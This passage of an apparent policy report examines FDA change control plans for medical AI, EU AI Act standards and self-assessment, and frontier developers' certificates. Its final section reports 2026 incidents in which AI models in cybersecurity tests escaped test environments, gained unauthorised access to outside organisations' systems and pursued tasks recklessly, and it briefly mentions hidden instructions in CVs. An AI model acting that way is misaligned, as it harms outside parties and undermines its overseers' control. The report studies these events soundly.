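Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of X-rays. For the cleared version's sensitivity, the lower limit is 0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.09 ÷ 1,000), or 88.1%, which is just above the floor. If the test set had only 200 fractures, the limit would be 85.8% and the same model would fail.

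The table gives the results for five possible updates, with lower limits in brackets. The update for children uses a separate test set of the same size.

| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more adult wrist X-rays | 93% (91.4%) | 86% (83.8%) | Record the change and release it |
| Support a machine named in the plan | 91% (89.2%) | 85% (82.8%) | Record the change and release it |
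| Retrain the model to mark more wrists as suspicious | 96% (94.8%) | 81% (78.6%) | Keep it back |
| Extend the program to children's wrists | 92% (90.3%) | 86% (83.8%) | Apply to the FDA |
| Retrain, but have one radiologist instead of three decide the correct answers | 94% (92.5%) | 87% (84.9%) | Probably apply to the FDA |

The third update scored above both floors, but its specificity was close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. If the manufacturer still thinks finding more fractures is worth the extra false alarms, it can apply for clearance in the ordinary way. The update for children did well but was not in the plan. The manufacturer did not follow the protocol for the last update, which the plan did cover. In a similar example from the FDA, the maker of ventilator software needs a new submission because it has to use a different method of establishing the correct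 answers.

Floors alone would allow the program to get worse. If the manufacturer released the first two updates in the order shown, sensitivity would fall from 93% to 91%, still well above the floor. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one.

Repeated attempts are another weakness. Suppose the developers produce 20 versions whose true sensitivity is exactly 88%, all of which easily pass on specificity. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing on sensitivity by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be:

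1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

The real figure would probably be lower, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes on the same X-rays. A good protocol should still limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

### Who checks the later versions?

When the FDA authorised the wrist program with this plan, it approved one existing version, a bounded set of future versions, and a method for deciding which of them the manufacturer may release. It has not examined the future versions. The authorisation still gives a hospital better evidence than the manufacturer's approved quality system alone, because each version must reach a stated level on a stated test.

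However, the manufacturer runs that test itself, and nobody independent has to repeat it before release. FDA inspectors can ask for the records later. When the manufacturer next applies for clearance, it should summarise its changes, but the agency does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. A manufacturer could carelessly let its developers see the test set, or dishonestly report only the successful attempt. Both would be harder if an independent laboratory kept the X-rays and counted the attempts.

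A plan can also go out of date. If hospitals start using portable X-ray machines that produce fainter images, the model might miss more fractures but still pass a test made from older images. This criteria gap would come from a single manufacturer's own criteria. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will add newer data and monitor performance in use, which should help. But changing the plan itself will generally require a new submission.

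### A model with new abilities

One of the FDA's examples in the 2024 edition is software that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the model to improve its sensitivity, as the plan allows, and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

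General-purpose models would cause this problem much more often. Suppose a hospital supplier uses a language model to summarise patients' records for doctors, and the model's developer replaces it with a more capable one. The new model might also suggest diagnoses, recommend doses and order tests. The supplier would have had to anticipate these abilities and say how it would test each one. Sensitivity and specificity work well for yes-or-no answers, but a summary is harder to score because it can omit an allergy even when every sentence is accurate.

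The supplier also has less control than the manufacturer of the wrist program. The FDA wants the protocol to describe the training data and the retraining method, which a company that buys its model may not know. Even a locked test set is less reliable here, because if its records were ever public, the developer may have trained the new model on them.

A supplier could reply that only the narrow task matters. It could block every function except summarising, have doctors write a test for omissions and errors, and require any replacement model to pass. This is a sensible way to limit the risk and might work for a modest upgrade from the same developer. But according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, current guidance does not give blanket permission for new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of models.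 The supplier would have to persuade the FDA that its test could reveal new kinds of error as well as known ones.

### How many devices have a plan?

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for these plans among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of the devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

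*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The samples probably differ. The first study averaged about 265 devices a year, which suggests that the 168 were only some of those authorised in 2024.

Both shares may understate the proportion of products that have a plan. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices, as copied in October 2026, and explains that successive versions of a product can have separate entries. Suppose one company updates its product five times under a plan, while another has no plan and gets a new clearance for each of its five updates. The first company has one entry and the second has six, so only one entry in seven has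 a plan even though half of the products do.

Even allowing for this, plans are uncommon. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suggest that manufacturers face unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may have little reason to write a plan because they don't intend to retrain their models.

Hospitals can't always find out what an authorised plan allows. Of the 43 plans, 90% had a publicly reported list of changes, 83% a publicly reported protocol, 74% a publicly reported plan for notifying users and 72% a publicly reported impact assessment. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. A hospital considering the wrist program should ask for the two floors and the latest version's results.

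### Clinical evidence and recalls

A plan can only preserve the performance that the manufacturer originally established, and the public evidence for that performance is often limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examines the public record for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023.

| Information reported | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
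| Type of study | 368 | 53% |
| Sample size | 323 | 47% |
| Whether researchers used existing data or collected new data | 305 | 44% |
| Some newly collected (prospective) data | 53 | 8% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 | 4% |
| A randomised trial | 6 | 1% |

The FDA may have seen evidence that the public record leaves out, so the missing entries do not prove that a manufacturer failed to test its device. But without that information, a hospital cannot judge whether the patients in the study resembled its own. The median sample size, where the manufacturer gave one, was 300. If a manufacturer tested a model on 300 people, half of them with the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. A plan that relied on a test this small could let through a noticeably worse version.

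Recalls are hard to interpret as a measure of safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers the AI devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024, including implants and imaging equipment as well as software sold on its own. If a manufacturer recalls a scanner because of a faulty cable, that counts as a recall of an AI device even though the model worked properly.

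Time on the market also affects the figures. If manufacturers recalled 1% of devices each year, about 10% would have been recalled after ten years on sale, compared with 2% after two. People are more likely to notice faults in widely used devices, and a careful manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. A gradual loss of accuracy may not appear in the FDA's data because, according to *AEGIS*, nobody has to report it.

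Recall figures can't yet show whether plans make devices safer. If 5% of AI devices had a recall and plans made no difference, researchers would expect about two recalls among the 43 devices with plans, with an 11% chance of none. A useful comparison would need many more devices with plans, and a group without plans that is similar in age, type and use.

### Two European laws, one update

In the EU, the maker of the wrist program has to consider both the medical device regulation and the AI Act. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, retraining may count as a "significant change" under the regulation and a "substantial modification" under the Act. Either can lead to a new conformity assessment, and because of the cost, manufacturers often sell a model that never changes.

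The AI Act has an exception similar to the American plan. A change does not require a new conformity assessment if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first one and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. One manufacturer might write that it will "retrain the model periodically to improve accuracy", and another might supply floors, a locked test set and a limit on attempts. Only the second description would let an assessor decide whether a new version was covered.

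The manufacturer could describe the retraining well enough to avoid a new assessment under the AI Act and still need one under the medical device regulation, which has no equivalent exception. A proposed reform would add predetermined change control plans to that regulation. Manufacturers could then plan an update once for both laws, but only if they foresaw it when they first applied.

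## What will conformity with the European AI Act's standards show?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers much more than medical software. It also treats AI as high-risk when it ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Its requirements are broad. For example, a provider (the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such words into steps that an engineer can follow and an assessor can check. The committee responsible had not finished any of these standards when the Act became law.

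### Five years to the first standard

The Commission asked for the standards before legislators had agreed on the law, and revised its request in 2025 to match the final text. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the original deadline |
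| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree on a faster procedure |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for uses such as recruitment, exams and credit |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

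Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the citation to 14 October and lists the legal act as Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The citation came about three years and five months after the first request.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for recruitment systems by 16 months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and to member states' delays in setting up authorities and arrangements for assessment. Finished standards would therefore not have solved the whole problem, because a provider that needed an outside assessment might have had nobody to carry it out.

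### Speed against consensus

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft, and then a formal vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an exception for AI. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before the enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. They hoped to have the standards by the end of 2026.

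The argument for speed is that firms cannot prepare for requirements they have not seen. A provider might need a year to change how it collects data and tests its systems, so a standard published a month before the duties began would help little. The public enquiry stays open to all national members, and JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately. The Commission also assesses each standard before citing it.

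The main objection concerns the postponed comments. Suppose that, during the enquiry on cybersecurity, one national body points out that the draft ignores instructions hidden in a job applicant's CV, but most members still approve it. Under the faster procedure, the organisations could publish the text with this known gap, and the Commission could then give the standard legal force. Few providers would go beyond a standard that the law accepts, so the gap might last until the next version.

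When CEN and CENELEC made this decision, the duties for recruitment systems were less than ten months away. They are now a year away, so the case for skipping a vote is weaker. A vote lasting a couple of months would still leave providers some time to prepare. The wait would probably be worthwhile for a serious omission that the committee could correct quickly, but holding up a whole standard over its wording would make less sense.

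The drafting process has also drawn complaints about openness. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The European Ombudsman records that the Commission, in its reply to her inquiry, said manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. Outsiders therefore have good reason to want to know who wrote a clause and which objections the committee rejected. Publishing the objections would also show buyers which dangers the committee had left for the next version.

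CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the standard, EN 18286, from the beginning and expects it to give consumers stronger safeguards.

### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that it mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one. Article 17 lists thirteen things that the system must include, among them:

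- a strategy for complying with the Act, including procedures for managing changes
- tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them
- procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data
- monitoring of the AI system after sale, and reporting of serious incidents
- a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for each of these tasks

A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have some of this already. But ISO/IEC 42001 helps a firm manage AI according to its own policy and objectives, while a quality system under Article 17 has to ensure that the firm complies with the Act.

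| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 and EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| What the system must achieve | The firm's own AI policy and objectives, and any requirements that apply to it | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Which risks matter | Those the firm identifies for itself, individuals and society | Above all, risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
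| What the firm may leave out | Controls it can justify not needing | Nothing the Act requires of it |

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and finds that the software gives low scores to people who took several years off to raise children. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm has to consider the effect on those applicants, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and might decide to accept the problem. Under the Act, the firm must treat the harm to applicants' rights as a risk in itself, however little it costs the firm. If the ranking broke EU discrimination law, it could count as a serious incident, which the firm would have to report to the authorities.

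The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because the provider still makes most of the judgments, including which tests to run, how often to run them, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act also lets a smaller firm use a simpler quality system if it keeps the "degree of rigour" needed to comply. An auditor checking such a system can overlook outdated tests as easily as an auditor of ISO/IEC 42001 can.

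### Does the presumption cover the quality system?

The Commission's citation of EN 18286 seems to give providers that follow the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 17. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), which announced the British version on 23 July, said that the standard provided a presumption of conformity with the Act. This was premature at best, since the Commission had not yet cited it.

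Even after the citation, the wording of Article 40 makes the claim doubtful. The law firm Osborne Clarke published the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For high-risk AI, Article 40(1) gives the presumption to *systems* that conform to a cited standard, and only for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter. Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 falls outside it, in Section 3. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

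The 2026 amendment left paragraph 1, which grants the presumption of conformity, unchanged. It does require the Commission to request further standards that would make it easier to comply with the AI Act and product laws together, and there it refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in both sections. Legislators apparently assumed that standards could give a presumption for Section 3 too, but this passage only instructs the Commission about future requests.

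The more natural reading is therefore that EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17. The quality system has to include the provider's risk management, so some of the standard's clauses may cover requirements in Section 2. If they do, the standard may support a presumption for that part of Section 2. A provider can check this in the annex that links the standard's clauses to the law, and in the Commission's decision.

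The difference may hardly matter in everyday dealings, because an authority is likely to accept following EN 18286 as good evidence of a proper quality system. In a dispute, though, a provider without the presumption would bear the burden of proof. Even if following EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, it does not create a presumption that the firm's ranking software is accurate.

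### Requirements without a pass mark

Evidence about the software itself has to come from the companion standards, which are meant to cover risk management, data quality and bias, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. EN 18286 was the first standard in the set to appear.

The companion standards are unlikely to set one minimum score for every system. They have to work for software that marks exams and software that controls a water supply, and an error rate tolerable in one could be disastrous in the other. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without setting a figure, and the provider has to state in the instructions the level and the metrics it used.

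In an invented test of the ranking software, a provider runs it on applications from 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. It shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women:

ratio of shortlisting rates = 24% ÷ 30% = 0.80

If the provider's own minimum is 0.75, the software passes. A competitor with a minimum of 0.90 would have to fix the same software before selling it. Both firms' decisions could conform to a standard that let providers set the minimum, although a court might still find the result discriminatory.

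A standard without a pass mark could still be very useful to an employer if it fixed the method, including which ratio to calculate, how to choose the applications and how many to use. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap with 1,000 applications from each sex, but it could easily do so with 100. An employer could compare products and set its own minimum if every provider had to publish the same ratio from the same kind of test. If providers chose their own measures, the employer would learn only that each had met its own target.

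Under Article 42, a system can be presumed to meet some of the Act's requirements without relying on these standards. If a provider trained and tested its system on data reflecting the setting where customers will use it, the system is presumed to meet the requirement that the data fit that setting. No outsider has to confirm that the data reflects the setting. A system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

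The 2026 amendment added another route for cybersecurity. A system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The first standard for that law came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. This route saves duplicated work, but general rules on passwords and updates might barely cover attacks specific to AI. To address this, the amendment's preamble limits the route to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act. A buyer worried about hidden instructions should therefore ask for that declaration and check whether it mentions them.

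### A recruitment program assesses itself

The firm with the ranking software doesn't need a certifier under Article 43, though it will probably look for one because its customers are used to asking for certificates. Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of that list follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body.

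The firm would proceed as follows:

1. It confirms that the software is high-risk. A program that scores individual applicants almost certainly is.
2. It sets up its quality system, tests the software and writes the technical documentation.
3. It checks that the quality system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and that its development work and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.
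4. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the software or its documents, and registers the system in an EU database.

The firm must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities if they give reasons for asking. Until they ask, it is possible that nobody outside the firm has read it.

An employer who buys the software sees a CE mark, which the Act defines as a marking by which the *provider* indicates conformity. The provider has approved its own work, without a certificate from an outside body. Even PIP's breast implants had an outside body's approval for their CE mark.

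The provider would assess itself whether or not it used harmonised standards. Using them would give it a presumption of conformity with the requirements they cover, and a clearer list of things to check. Without them, it would have to explain in its quality system how else it ensures compliance.

Self-assessment is defensible for some of these systems. A provider must sign a legal declaration and can face heavy fines, and notified bodies could not quickly examine every recruitment, exam and credit program in Europe. But applicants rarely learn why a program ranked them low, so they cannot easily report faults. Coglianese and Lazer's warning about firms that would rather not look for hazards also applies, since thorough bias testing may reveal a problem that is expensive to fix.

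The Act relies partly on the employer to notice problems. Employers must monitor the software according to its instructions, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell applicants that they are using it. A city government would also have to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, while most private employers would not. An employer can ask the provider for its test results, or hire someone to test the software on past applications.

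A certifier could also offer the firm a voluntary certificate for EN 18286. This would be better evidence that the firm follows its procedures than the firm's own word, but it would not certify the software.

### Older systems and later changes

Some systems on sale after December 2027 will not have gone through even a self-assessment. If a provider lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the Act's cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without new certification as long as the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly after that date, the system must comply in full.

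The exemption spares firms from repeating finished work, but it also gives them a reason not to change an old design. In 2029, an employer could choose between a new program whose provider has declared that it complies and an old one that never had to comply. The employer should ask the old program's provider for the date of the first sale and a list of changes since then.

If a later change to the ranking software requires a new assessment, the provider again carries it out itself.

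### When a missing standard brings in an outsider

The rules are different for point 1 of Annex III, which covers biometric systems. These include emotion recognition software, which infers people's feelings from their faces or voices. The Act generally bans this at work and in schools, but a company could sell it to a shop that wants to know whether customers are annoyed.

| | Provider has fully applied harmonised standards for the system | Provider has not, or there are none |
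|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, exams, credit | Provider assesses itself | Provider assesses itself |
| Emotion recognition and other biometric systems | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | A notified body assesses the quality system and technical documentation |

The Commission can write common specifications if standards are late or inadequate, and for the purposes of this table they have the same effect as standards. EN 18286 alone would be unlikely to be enough for self-assessment, because the provider has to use the standards to show that the system meets Articles 8 to 15.

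For biometric systems, a missing standard leads to more outside scrutiny. If the duties had begun in August 2026, a company would have needed a notified body to assess a new emotion-recognition product, because no standards for such systems were ready. By December 2027 the standards may exist, and the company could then assess the product itself.

This makes some sense if the standard is good. Without an agreed test, a provider could choose one that its product was sure to pass, so an independent expert is more useful. Once a good standard exists, an authority can check the provider's results against it. But a standard for emotion recognition might require a provider to measure how often the software's labels agree with those of human observers. The software could do well on this measure and still be wrong about what people feel, because the observers may also be guessing from faces. A self-assessment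 against such a standard would leave a criteria gap that a sceptical notified body might have noticed.

A notified body's certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years, so it can become outdated too. Under the amended Act, biometric systems are currently the only use in Annex III that outside assessment concerns. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other uses in that annex, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

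### Challenging a cited standard

A citation in the Official Journal does not expire automatically. If EN 18286 or a companion standard became outdated, it would keep its legal effect until the Commission withdrew or replaced the citation.

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation lets a member state or the European Parliament object that a standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission consults the national governments and then keeps, restricts or withdraws its reference to the standard. In 2015, for example, it kept a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded part of its provisions on how well the driver of a hydraulic excavator can see. A rejected job applicant has no right to start this procedure and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

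A restriction would also require providers of biometric systems to use a notified body for the restricted part of the standard, so a successful objection would restore outside scrutiny where the standard was weak. Providers of recruitment software would lose the presumption of conformity on that point but would continue to assess themselves.

Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt common specifications only if the Official Journal does not already cite a standard covering the requirements, and no citation is likely within a reasonable time. To replace an outdated standard with common specifications, it would first have to withdraw the reference, which could leave providers with neither a standard nor specifications to follow for a while. It would be faster for JTC 21 to revise the standard, as it has promised to do in response to the comments it postponed.

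Authorities do not have to wait for either. If they find that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, they can require the provider to address that risk. The presumption also applies only as far as the standard covers the requirement. If a cybersecurity standard does not cover hidden instructions, an authority could argue that following it does not show that a system is protected against them. The provider would reply that the standard was supposed to cover cybersecurity as a whole, and a vague annex would make this dispute hard to settle.

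These procedures may change. The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation, and OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, responded to the proposal in October 2026 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### When does an old standard become a legal shield?

Some American states also reward firms for following a standard, but their laws usually offer a defence in court, and the firm has to prove that it qualifies.

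Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence if someone sues it over a data breach and claims that its security was inadequate. The business must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or one of NIST's, but it does not need a certificate. When a framework changes, the business has one year to conform to the new version.

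This deadline is much shorter than the three-year transition to the current ISO/IEC 27001. From October 2023 to October 2025, a business could have held a valid certificate for the old edition even though its programme no longer qualified for the defence.

A deadline that starts with a revision doesn't help until a committee revises the text. In 2021, an Ohio business could still rely on the 2013 edition, which had no specific control on the use of cloud services. But the law also requires the programme to be designed to protect against anticipated threats. If a business moved its customers' data to the cloud without considering the risks, a court could reject the defence even though the framework didn't mention them.

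Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, contains a different kind of defence. A firm can avoid liability for a violation that it discovers itself, for instance through testing or user feedback. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the firm substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's risk framework for generative AI or with another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as legislators passed it in 2024, likewise offered a defence to firms that found and corrected a violation and followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so anyone relying on that defence needs to check the text now in force.

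A defence that depends on discovering the violation gives firms a reason to look for hazards they might otherwise prefer not to find. It also helps when standards are outdated, because a firm that tests its AI system for new attacks may find a problem that no framework lists. But a firm could find a violation, claim the defence and do little for the people already harmed. Colorado's original condition that the firm also correct the violation was better in this respect.

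Even the "most recent version" of a standard may be years old. An old standard is most likely to shield a firm when the law accepts it as sufficient and lets the firm ignore dangers it knows about, and nobody has set a date for reviewing the standard. Legislators could prevent this by denying the defence, or the EU's presumption, to a firm that knew of a serious risk the standard did not cover and did nothing. Proving what a firm knew is difficult, but its test records, incident reports and warnings from suppliers would often be enough.

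## What do the certificates held by frontier AI developers cover?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly hold certificates that cover how they manage information security or AI. Business customers often ask for these certificates before signing a contract. The AI Act's standards for high-risk systems apply to particular uses, such as ranking job applicants, and frontier models can serve most of these uses and many others.

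### Which certificates the developers advertise

The table lists the main certificates and reports that six companies advertise for their AI. IBM is not usually considered a frontier developer, but its certificate is a useful comparison.

| Company | Certificate or report | What it covers, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 | Listed for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
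| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and other products for organisations |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models |
| xAI | SOC 2 | Details available to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| IBM | ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system for its Granite language models |

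An API lets customers' programs send requests to a model. Anthropic has a separate page for consumer products such as Claude Free and Pro. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a document from the software reseller Carahsoft, describes the API as running in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A production environment is the set of computers that serves customers, and a company may train and test new models elsewhere.

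OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as the "API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for businesses, schools and developers, but not the ChatGPT most people use at home. It is less clear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. StackPosture, an independent tracker, recorded one on OpenAI's portal in June 2026, but OpenAI's list from July has no column for it.

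The table's entries for Google, Microsoft and xAI are based on Google's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, Microsoft's page on Copilot and its announcement about Azure and Security Copilot, and xAI's answers to customers' questions. Microsoft sells access to models from many developers through Azure AI Foundry. A bank that uses another company's model through Azure can rely on Microsoft's certificate as evidence of how Microsoft manages its AI platform, but not of how the other company trained the model. IBM's certificate relates more directly to the models because it covers the management system for a named model family, as Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

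### Training, internal use and catastrophic risks

Customers may care about more than the product they are buying. The next table compares what the two kinds of assurance cover.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Products for customers | Covered if the scope names them | Covered if the scope names them |
| Training new models | OpenAI's public list does not mention it | Anthropic mentions designing and developing AI systems, while Google names products and platforms |
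| The developer's own use of its models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's public lists do not mention it | Anthropic's public list does not mention it |
| Catastrophic risks | No specific criterion | The firm must consider effects on society, but decides which risks are acceptable |

A certificate may cover an activity that the public list omits. The people who train models may use the same offices, accounts and security staff as those who run the API, and an auditor would then see some of the controls that protect training. A customer needs the full scope statement and the statement of applicability to find out what the certificate covers.

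One reason this matters is theft. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by authors from more than two dozen organisations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a company may protect its public API well but its training systems badly. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model without any of the API's safeguards. According to the proposal, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

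The way companies describe their certificates can encourage customers to infer too much. Google (2024) announced that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". On its page about the standard, however, Google says that ISO 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls". The second description is much closer to what certifiers assess. An auditor can find that Google follows its own procedures without determining that every decision about Gemini was responsible.

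### Anthropic's certificate and the 2026 incidents

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by the accredited certifier Schellman, in January of that year. It described the certificate as independent validation that it had a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks, including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the certificate but gives no scope statement, so customers have to look for one on Anthropic's Trust Center. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate would run until about January 2028.

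Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident from its own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

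The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). One outside partner had built the exercises in all four cases. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the cyber misuse safeguards it puts on released products.

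Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, tending to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

These events are compatible with a valid certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that the company broke a requirement of the standard or that Schellman missed a nonconformity.

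Whether the certificate covered the exercises depends on its scope. If the scope included only commercial products, it might have excluded exercises on unreleased models, and two of the four models were an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. If the scope included developing and testing models, it probably covered the exercises, and Anthropic would have had to manage their risks even though a partner built the exercises.

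In that case, an auditor could ask to see:

- how Anthropic assessed the risk of running models without their usual safeguards
- how it divided responsibilities with the partner
- whether anyone had checked that the test environment was isolated
- how it investigated the incidents and looked for others

The standard would give the auditor grounds to ask these questions, but it does not specify how to isolate a test network. Suppose Anthropic had assessed the risk, obtained the partner's written assurance and followed its own procedure for accepting it. The auditor might find that check too weak for the risk, but would need to show which requirement had not been met before recording a nonconformity.

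Anthropic's response resembles what the standard's clause on corrective action requires. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and used a model to review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity. It also set new requirements for partners and added tests for the behaviour. This is the company's own account, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is investigating independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

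An annual audit can add little when the company does not know about a problem. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. If its auditors had visited in April, staff could not have told them about it, and the auditors would have been very unlikely to sample that transcript.

Anthropic's tests before release also did not reveal that its models would behave this badly. The company had never tried an exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted systems. If it otherwise followed its test plan, the omission would be a criteria gap, since neither the standard nor the plan required such an exercise. A customer who took "systems behave as intended" as a promise about the models would also have misread the certificate.

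A better process could still have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told Fortune (2026) that safety increasingly depends on governing what authority AI agents have and which actions need approval. An auditor can check these controls.

### What rules apply to the models?

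No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models yet, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out. The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

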